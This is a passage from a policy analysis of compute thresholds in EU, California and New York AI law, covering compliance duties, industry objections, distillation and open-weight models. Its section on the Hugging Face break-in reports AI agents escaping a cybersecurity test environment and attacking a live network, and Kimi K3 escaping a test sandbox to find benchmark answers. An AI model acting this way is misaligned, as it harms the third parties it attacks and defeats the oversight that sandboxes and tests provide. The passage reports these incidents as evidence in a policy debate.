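A provider must plan for security threats that include insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced hackers who have several months and up to €1 million to spend. The listed protections include encrypting the model's parameters, recording every device that stores them and checking the backgrounds of staff who have access to them. These duties end once the provider publishes the parameters.

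Before releasing a model, the provider puts all of this into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the report, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable and includes all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation. For its most capable models, the provider generally has to update the report every six months.

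The company must also divide responsibility for risk among its board, its executives and its operational staff. It can satisfy the code by giving oversight to a board committee and putting monitoring under an executive who does not run research or products. It must report an incident within two days of learning that the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A single death requires a report, whereas the American laws set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

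| Step | Staff | Outsiders | Delay before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Risk managers and lawyers | Not required | Must be final two weeks before |
| Risk identification | Specialists in each main risk | Not required | Part of the full assessment |
| Evaluation | Qualified testing teams | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | About four weeks for most evaluations |
| Acceptance and safeguards | Senior managers and engineers | Not required | Until the provider judges the risks acceptable |
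| Security | Security engineers | Reviews if in-house expertise falls short | No fixed period |
| Model Report | Evaluators and technical writers | Any reports from outside evaluators | Due by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Responsibility | Board members and executives | External assurance as appropriate | None |
| Incident reports | Investigators | Not required | None |

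The length of the delay depends on how many people the provider can assign. If each of the four compulsory risks needs one 20-day evaluation, a company with four testing teams finishes in four weeks, while a company with one team takes 16. Either can save time by starting before training ends. The AI Office does not have to approve the Model Report before release, so the delay under this chapter comes from the provider's own assessment.

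Two exceptions help companies behind the frontier, though unevenly. The first lets a provider skip the outside evaluations and the public summary of its Model Report if its model performs no better than a "safe reference model" and shows no sign of greater risk. But the provider needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it has for its own earlier models and may have for some open-weight ones. A newcomer therefore cannot easily compare its first large model with Google's, even if Google's is far more capable, the way Google can compare a new model with its previous one. The second exception is easier for a newcomer to use, because it lifts the security duties from any model less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download.

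### Relief for smaller companies

The code makes allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, which EU law generally limits to fewer than 250 employees, and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps". These companies may put less detail in their Model Reports. They may also assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations and access for researchers. Under the preamble, they may also be exempt from some reporting commitments.

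In its comments on the first draft of the code, ACT (2024), a technology trade association, supported a risk-based approach but asked for clear measures to limit the burden on small companies, and for ready-made templates for documentation, risk assessment and transparency. The final code includes a documentation template and allows small companies lighter reporting.

None of this removes the expensive steps. A company with 60 employees and a model above the threshold still has to evaluate the model, justify its release and, unless an exception applies, protect it against professional hackers. California's revenue test would normally exempt the same company from writing a framework. The drafters could do little to copy that approach, because the code explains how to comply with the Act and cannot change whom the Act covers.

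### Objections to the line, the duties and the copyright rules

Meta refused to sign the code of practice. On 18 July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Euronews (2025) reported. He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said Meta shared other businesses' concerns about overreach, according to Reuters text republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

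Kaplan's two charges concern the duties, and neither depends on where the threshold is set. His quoted statement names no particular measure, but the chapter contains some that could support him. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't require outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing" only where appropriate. The code makes outside testing the default. It also bars providers from retaliating against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, and requires Model Reports to outline how the provider means to develop the model over the next six months. Article 55 contains none of these details. Still, a duty to "assess and mitigate" risk would mean little if a provider could assess its own model however it liked. Whether the code exceeds the Act depends on how much a court would read into those general words.

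The complaint about uncertainty is easier to support. Much of the chapter depends on what is "appropriate" or "state of the art", and the state of the art changes as research advances. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of just the commitment on allocating responsibility. It examines how providers should interpret the commitment and which parts they should do first, and offers a checklist. A company that had to assign those responsibilities in 2025 did so without that guidance.

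Google signed, but with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, acknowledged that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but warned in Google's announcement that Europe could hold back the development and release of models if its rules departed from EU copyright law, slowed approvals or forced companies to reveal trade secrets. The last two concerns are about duties, and the chapter gives some basis for the worry about secrets, since Model Reports describe a model's architecture, its training method and plans for its successors. The AI Office must keep those reports confidential, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information from their published summaries. The risk to secrets therefore depends mainly on how well the AI Office protects them.

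Walker's first worry, about copyright, is unrelated to the 10^25 line, because copyright duties apply to every general-purpose model. Raising the line to 10^26 or abolishing the upper tier would not change them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which the compute line triggers, and refused the two chapters that apply regardless of systemic risk. Agence Europe described both companies as having strong reservations, but xAI's choice is poor evidence that the safety duties are too heavy.

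According to GuruFocus, about 45 industry groups asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in July 2025 to delay the Act's rollout for two years, fearing that strict rules would drive talent and capital out of Europe. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the EU later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, until December 2027 or August 2028. The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models.

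The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter made the most detailed objection to the 10^25 FLOP threshold itself. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explained that they had assumed only about five to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. They thought the threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed, because it then applied to a handful of models. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

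This argument about over-inclusion is stronger than any in Meta's or Google's public statements. At the chip rents assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, far below the $100 million floor in SB 1047. The chapter's requirements suit companies like OpenAI and Google, which already employ teams to test for weapons risks and sabotage, much better than a company with one $14 million model, and the allowances for small firms only partly close the gap. One can accept the drafters' complaint and still think every measure in the chapter is reasonable for the companies they had in mind.

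Open-weight developers have a further difficulty, similar to the one Meta would have faced under SB 1047. The code requires safeguards robust enough for the way the provider distributes the model, and it specifically mentions fine-tuning attacks. It does not ban open-weight releases, and it suggests withholding the parameters only at first as one safeguard. But if safeguards can't contain a model's dangerous abilities once the parameters are published, the provider has to remove those abilities in training or keep the model closed.

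### Replies from the Commission, the drafters and the signatories

The European Commission answers the charge of overreach by saying that signing is voluntary. Its official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, presents signing as a way to reduce paperwork and gain legal certainty compared with proving compliance by other means. It also describes the safety chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". That description matches the drafters' intention, but it will stay accurate only if the Commission adjusts the threshold or exempts models from it as training compute grows.

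The drafters defended the duties but asked for changes to the system around them. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, while acknowledging difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The text gives providers some flexibility, because effort should be proportionate to the risk and a company may use a different method if it can show results at least as good. To keep the coverage narrow, the drafters wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a fast way to contest it, and consider tests based on capabilities as well as compute. They also proposed that the Commission announce an enforcement priority of pursuing only risks specific to the frontier. They recommended revising the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, so that companies could plan ahead.

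Companies that signed in full were more measured. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said the company wanted to find a way to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Google promised to work with the office to keep the code proportionate. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Pleias and LINAGORA. Meta and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

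The list of signatories shows that most leading Western developers considered the code tolerable, but not that they considered it cheap to follow or well designed. The Act binds them whether or not they sign, so their alternative was to devise and defend their own way of complying. The smaller signatories are even weaker evidence, because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that has never trained such a model can sign all three chapters without taking on any of the safety work.

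### What signing changes

A signatory can point to the code when the AI Office asks how it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. But under the code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently, which gives them a say in how its vaguer terms are interpreted. If the Commission fines a signatory, the Act requires it to take the company's commitments under the code into account.

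A provider that has not signed the code still has every duty in the Act. It must notify the Commission when a model meets the systemic-risk conditions, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. But it cannot use the code to show that it has done so. The Commission states that xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright through "alternative adequate means". Meta must do the same for all three subjects the code covers. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reported that companies outside the code might also face more scrutiny.

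Meta's alternative to signing the code may look much like the code in practice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. An official assessing Meta's own approach would naturally compare it with what Google and OpenAI have promised. Although Meta would still have to evaluate its models, refusing to sign lets it contest a particular measure, such as compulsory outside evaluators, without breaking a public commitment.

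Providers get extra time to bring older models into compliance, with a deadline of 2 August 2027 for those released before 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The extra time applies to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which exceeds the EU's threshold and was released in July 2024, but would not apply to a new Meta model of the same size.

### Enforcement since August 2026

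For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not punish breaches. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to fix a problem, and restrict a model's access to the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine.

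The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expected companies to have checked whether they met the criteria for systemic risk, prepared their documents and either signed the code or found another way to comply with all three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

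Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. She would not name them, and said the office had skipped others because it was already in close contact with them. The office asked how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. The requests followed several widely reported security incidents at large AI laboratories that summer, which made it harder to dismiss the security duties as paperwork. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. In this first round, the copyright duties, which apply regardless of the compute threshold, appear to have reached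 more companies than the safety duties that depend on it.

The office has limited capacity to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), although the code's drafters had urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100. A staff of 36 could assign more than two people to each of 15 providers, but with 100 providers, each official would have almost three. Officials would then have to divide their attention between reports from companies far behind the frontier and reports from those at it. Covering too many models would therefore weaken supervision of the dangerous ones, in addition to burdening the providers of harmless ones.

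The maximum fine is larger for a small provider than for a large one, relative to turnover. It is €15 million or 3 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with €50 million in turnover, that is 30 percent of a year's sales. The Commission has to keep any fine proportionate and may never approach the maximum for such a company, but a start-up's investors would have to consider the possibility before paying for a training run that crosses the threshold.

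## The case that dangerous systems fall below the line

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The first reason he gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". This was nearly the opposite of the complaint from the bill's opponents, who had argued that it covered too many developers.

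He also objected that the bill covered too much. It applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, he wrote, and ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Reporters had trouble summarizing the two objections together. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports in its opening sentence that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad".

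### Whether the two complaints conflict

If a legislature can change only the threshold, the two complaints require opposite changes. Lowering it from 10^26 operations to 10^24 would cover more of the small models that worried Newsom, along with a much larger number of harmless ones. Raising it would exempt some harmless large models and probably some dangerous ones too.

The legislature could resolve this conflict by adopting a test that closely tracks danger, which would cover the small dangerous model and exempt the large harmless one. Newsom asked whether the law should be based on cost and computing or on a system's "actual risks". But he did not propose a test, and the capability triggers others have suggested have their own problems.

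The only alternative he hints at in his message is basing rules on the setting in which people use a system. That would address his second complaint but do little about his first. Someone who downloads a model to help make a pathogen is not using it in a high-risk setting such as a bank or a hospital, so a law about those settings would not apply to the developer. Zvi Mowshowitz, the writer who had defended SB 1047, similarly argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a company has developed a system unsafely, the state has no way to enforce limits on what users do with it.

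The "false sense of security" argument counts against the bill only if the public or the legislature relaxes because a law exists. If neither does, a law that covers four dangerous models out of five leaves the fifth as unregulated as it was before. That gap is a reason to add to SB 1047, but a weak reason to have no law at all.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and makes no provision for small specialized models. Its duties are much lighter than those in the vetoed bill, and it leaves a slightly wider gap in coverage because it exempts developers with modest revenue from most of those duties. Judging by the law he signed, the complaint about burdens mattered more to him than the complaint about small models.

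### Less training for the same ability

Developers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, which reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold works less well over time. The Tencent Technology article *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* credits such changes with a nearly 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency for Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

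Suppose, for illustration, that the whole field made a gain of that size every year. If an ability takes *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years

compute needed = *C* / *g*^*t*.

An ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would drop below the American threshold in about nine months and below the European one in a little over three years. The laws would still cover the largest developers, who would have moved on to stronger models, but they would no longer cover everyone who could match the frontier models of the first year.

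Whether that matters depends on whether a model's danger is absolute or relative to the best models available. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is about as dangerous in 2029 as in 2026, even if much better models exist by then. The danger from cyberattacks is partly relative, because defenders can use the better models to find and fix flaws before attackers with older ones exploit them.

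An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows a limit to that advantage. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix some time before the update reaches users. Defenders have already found the flaw by then, but the published fix helps attackers find it too. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was capable enough to do this despite being several months behind the frontier.

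### Distillation and New York's amendment

Distillation is another way to produce a capable small model. The small model (the student) gains many of the abilities of a large model (the teacher). The operations used to train the teacher do not count toward the student's total unless the law adds them.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call this the "distillation loophole" in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Its widely quoted $6 million budget left out the computing behind DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model from which, they write, the company had partly distilled V3.

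Suppose training a teacher model took 2 × 10^26 operations and training its student took 10^24. The student is at 1 percent of the American threshold if only its own training counts, and at about twice the threshold if the teacher's counts too. Casper and colleagues favor including the teacher. They report that the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines also did so, whereas the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving it out. Casper and colleagues would still exclude the computing behind any model that is already free to download, because such models give everyone the same starting point. This exception is reasonable, but it means a company distilling somebody else's open-weight model would count only its own computing.

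New York briefly addressed this problem in the original RAISE Act, which had a clause covering models distilled at a cost above $5 million. But according to the law firm Alston & Bird, the act's duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A newcomer that distilled another company's model for $6 million and did nothing else would not have been covered. In practice, the clause mainly extended the big laboratories' duties to their own smaller models.

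Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the agreed amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

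The amendment removed the distillation clause, apparently because New York adopted California's definition almost word for word. Hochul's quoted objection was to breadth and vagueness, not to distilled models in particular. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the same amendment dropped the annual audit and the ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law that distilled models escaped is therefore much lighter than the one that originally covered them, so excluding them reduces safety less than it would have in December.

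Cost and computing can also diverge without distillation. Paying experts to write training material is expensive but uses no computing, while generating it by machine is cheap but uses a lot. A model that gets its ability from a modest amount of expert-written material could therefore cost a great deal and still fall below a compute threshold. SB 1047 and New York's original act covered a new model only if it met both a compute test and a cost test, so a model that failed either one was not covered. Casper and colleagues recommend covering models that meet either of two separate tests, which would miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones. Some developers might also stay below a threshold on purpose.

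### Computing at the time of use

Training compute stops accumulating when training ends, but a model's performance can keep improving. A user can have it reason for longer, make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one, or work with search tools and a permanent memory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to regulate models while they run, finds that the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order set thresholds for training compute but none for inference compute.

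Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model uses more compute when answering. He offers no measurements for these figures, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whose work he summarizes, goes further. She argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

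Adding inference to the count would not solve this. Producing a token takes roughly two operations for every parameter the model uses, and Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. An attacker who generated a billion tokens with it would therefore use about 2 × 10^20 operations, or two millionths of the American threshold of 10^26. Counting every user's tokens together would mostly measure popularity. A harmless chatbot of the same size would cross the threshold after about 480 trillion tokens, whatever people had asked it.

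Timing is also a problem, because an advance trigger applies before release, when the developer cannot know how much computing power users will later use. If the model is open-weight, the developer may never find out.

### Small models that know biology

Newsom wrote of "specialized" models, and the usual example comes from biology. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help a scientist alter a virus, even though it can't do general tasks such as writing an email. The American state laws would not cover it, because its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations and because those laws apply only to general-purpose models. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk also apply only to general-purpose models.

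Biden's executive order addressed this with a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. No state replaced that threshold after President Trump revoked the order. At the chip rental prices assumed earlier, a run of that size costs about $140,000, which a well-funded university laboratory can afford. A threshold that low would cover many academic groups working on vaccines or inherited diseases. In New York, it would also miss some of the models it was meant for, because the state exempts academic research.

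Newsom did not name a dangerous biology model, and his phrase "may emerge" was a forecast. Anyone who wanted to use such a model for harm would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The law certainly has a gap, but the public record of the veto is not enough to judge how much danger the gap leaves uncovered.

### Valuable companies with small sales

The three state laws apply their $500 million revenue test to the previous calendar year. The test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but it also exempts companies that have a lot of money from investors and revenue below the threshold, including several Chinese developers of open-weight models.

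Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, passed $100 million in early March 2026 and $300 million in mid-June, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026). Over roughly the same period its valuation rose from about $4.3 billion to $35 billion, and by the time of the article it was seeking new funding at $50 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, gives the same June revenue. In 2026 the laws would use the company's actual 2025 sales, which must have been far below $500 million.

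The table converts LatePost's figures in yuan at about 6.7 to the dollar.

| Developer | Actual sales in 2026 | Annualized rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Not disclosed | More than $300 million in June |
| DeepSeek | About $71 million, January to July | Not disclosed |
| Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai | About $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion in August |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | More than $800 million in August |

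The exemption only delays coverage for a company that sells well. If Zhipu's sales stayed at the August rate, it would bring in about $530 million in the last four months of 2026 alone and would meet the revenue test from 2027, though Zhipu has not explained what its annualized figure includes. DeepSeek, by contrast, earned about $10 million a month in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, it could stay exempt for years while releasing models that compete with Zhipu's.

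An exempt company whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations still has the lighter duties, but it does not have to say in advance how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. That requirement is the part of these laws most likely to change what a developer does.

### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models are the best test of whether these gaps let dangerous systems escape the rules. Their developers often have less money and computing power than the leading laboratories, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Two analyses from late 2026 estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a general index and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind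 on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests.

| Comparison | Open-weight model | Its score | Best closed score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 368 | 93 days |
| General index, best American open model | Amazon Ergo | 323 | 368 | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 160 | 171 | 6 to 7 months |

The lags are not new. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which caused alarm in early 2025, was 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The real lags are probably longer, because the leading laboratories may have had stronger private models at the time.

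The cybersecurity lag is longer, but Epoch calculated it before the weights of K3.1 Pro were available. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. They place GLM-5.3 between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April.

On either measure, a law that covers only frontier developers provides a head start of three to seven months. That is long enough to warn software makers about a new kind of attack, but probably not to repair every old system. Afterwards, anyone can download roughly the same ability, and the duties on frontier developers no longer contain it.

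### Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro is the strongest current candidate for a dangerous model that the American laws miss. Before releasing it, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. Kimi K3, the previous model, had solved 33.3 percent, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent.

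The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only a small part of the gain since July. Moonshot says the model remains behind the best closed models. A joint assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) had likewise found the older K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. But the score on Moonshot's own test rose so much between the two versions that this finding is a poor guide to K3.1 Pro.

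Nobody outside Moonshot can say for certain which thresholds K3 crosses. 腾讯科技 reports that the company has not disclosed how many chips it used to train the model, for how long, or on how much text. Moonshot may have reasons for silence beyond commercial secrecy, since the White House accused it in July of using Nvidia chips that US export rules ban. But K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so by a rough calculation its initial training would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 at about 16 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 at about 160 trillion. The first figure is close to the 15 trillion tokens in this account's opening example, and the second is more than ten times that amount.

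The later training complicates the estimate. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", mainly for reinforcement learning. The state laws count that compute, as Cooley notes, so it could push a model over a threshold that the original training run had not reached. K3.1 Pro probably exceeds the EU's threshold but may well fall short of the American one. Even if it exceeded both, Moonshot would avoid the heavier state duties because its revenue is too low.

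Solving 81 percent of a company's own exploit tasks shows that a model that may have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can do skilled offensive work that its predecessor mostly could not do three months earlier. It does not show that the model could cause $1 billion in damage in one incident, as the state definitions require, so the score alone does not settle whether this omission is dangerous. Even if the state duties had applied, they would have changed little. Moonshot would have had to publish its risk assessment, but none of the three laws forbids a developer from releasing a model's weights.

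The danger from open-weight models released abroad is weak evidence for lowering the threshold, because a lower threshold would do little to reduce it. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out that US regulators cannot directly control a Chinese laboratory's open release. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, concluded that America should avoid approval requirements and address risks in a targeted way. New York could still apply its law to a foreign company whose model operates in the state, and the EU could restrict a model's access to its market, but neither could recall copies that people had already downloaded.

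### The break-in at Hugging Face

One of the most serious attacks that AI agents have carried out by themselves involved a developer well above every threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen, a defense contractor with a cybersecurity business, the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped their test environment and entered the company's live network, completing every stage of the attack on their own.

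Booz Allen places the Hugging Face attack in a short history of autonomous attacks. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that its own model, Claude, had conducted almost entirely. In August 2026, suspected Chinese government hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country. The 2025 campaign and the Hugging Face attack both involved companies that the state laws cover. Booz Allen does not identify the model used in the August 2026 attack.

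This is evidence that the thresholds target the right companies, and it partly answers the objection about inference compute. Running many agents is expensive, and the companies best able to afford it are mostly those that can afford the largest training runs. A small developer's model might be equally capable when a rich user runs it, but there would have to be such a user who wanted to cause harm.

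Still, three attacks are too few to show where most of the danger lies, and attacks involving large developers' models are more likely to become known. OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own systems and could investigate the attacks. Someone who runs a downloaded model on private hardware reports to nobody, so an attack with an open-weight model may never be traced to that model. In at least one milder parallel, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin.

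California's law had applied to OpenAI since January, but it did not prevent the July attack, in which the company's agents broke into another company's systems. Someone who thinks the rules cover too few systems can fairly reply that the incident is better evidence of weak duties than of where the threshold should be.

### Harms that no compute threshold would reach

Newsom's remarks about critical decisions and sensitive data raise a separate objection that critics of catastrophic-risk laws often make. The people AI harms today are more likely to be job applicants, tenants and borrowers than victims of a cyberattack on the power grid, and the systems that harm them can be tiny. Suppose a program scores job applications using 100 adjustable numbers and is trained by going through a million past applications 100 times. By the formula for training compute, that takes about 6 × 10^10 operations,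 less than a thousandth of a trillionth of the American threshold, and a laptop can do it in seconds. The program can still reject women or older applicants at a higher rate if past employers did.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because a line low enough to cover this program would cover almost all software that learns from data. The usual reply is that other laws govern such harms according to what a system does. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination in hiring on grounds such as race and sex, whether a manager or a program makes the choice, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits similar discrimination in lending. The EU's AI Act classifies many systems used in hiring and credit as high-risk, with no minimum amount of computing. Newsom made a version of this reply when he noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills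 on specific, known AI risks in the 30 days before the veto.

The reply is right that a law against catastrophic harm is not under-inclusive for leaving out a biased hiring program, because the law targets a different kind of harm. But the reply is less reassuring about whether people are protected from such programs. An applicant rarely learns that a program turned her down, let alone how it treated others, so she may have a legal right but no evidence to enforce it. The EU has rules meant to supply some of that evidence, but it has postponed them until December 2027 or August 2028.

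## The case for a high trigger as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that a threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but they argue that these errors matter less if crossing it leads only to an examination. Heim and Koessler (2024) made this argument in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. They call training compute an "initial filter" for choosing which models a regulator should examine. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on what the examination finds.

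### Why compute comes first

A first filter has to work early and with little effort. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company renting out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's technical secrets. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, adds that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

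Heim and Koessler accept that tests of a model's abilities track danger better than compute does. But nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before it is released.

They also argue that developers can't easily game a compute threshold, because training with less compute to stay under it generally produces a weaker model. Better algorithms weaken this link, but gradually and for everyone. Training that follows the main run is a bigger problem. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore it, since it usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run. But by their own figures, it could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then improves it by the equivalent of a fivefold increase, the model performs like one trained with 3 × 10^26, but its official count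 barely rises and stays below the American threshold. The EU and the states do count later training, but this helps only where that training uses a great deal of compute, as Moonshot's apparently did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The argument for a high trigger rests on cost. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, relies on the point that small companies and universities cannot afford training runs large enough to reach it. For developers who can, at the chip rents assumed earlier, duties costing $1 million would add about 0.7 percent to the price of a run of 10^26 operations and 7 percent to one at the EU's threshold of 10^25.

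### Examining before restricting

Transformer describes a two-stage system for "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but a coming one might. In late 2024 a regulator could have set the trigger above the computing power used for GPT-4 and below what OpenAI was expected to use for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above the trigger for abilities such as helping to build a biological weapon or copying itself. The state would restrict only the models that the tests showed to be dangerous. If a whole generation of models passed the tests, the regulator would raise the trigger.

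The alternative is to test everything, which Transformer says would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. The earlier example of a hundred invented models shows when a filter is justified. The trigger there covered 23 models, including four of the five dangerous ones. If tests cost $1 million each, testing the other 77 costs $77 million and finds one more dangerous model, avoiding $10 million in harm. If tests cost $100,000 each, the same search costs $7.7 million and is worth doing, so the case for a filter weakens as testing gets cheaper.

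The case for a high trigger also depends on timing. Transformer's scheme is designed to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, and the article explicitly leaves open whether the trigger should later rise with the frontier or fall as smaller models gain the ability. That question was easier to leave open in 2024. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, cites apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. Once one model has a dangerous ability, a trigger that keeps rising will exempt cheaper models that acquire it later.

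*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* offers the partial answer that careful work at the frontier gives others time to prepare defenses before an ability spreads. That time is limited because open-weight models are only a short way behind the frontier.

### When covering a model pays

The defenders' view of the two errors can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes severe harm if the duties do not apply, *L* the size of the loss, *e* the share of that expected loss that the duties prevent, and *c* the cost of complying. Covering the model pays when

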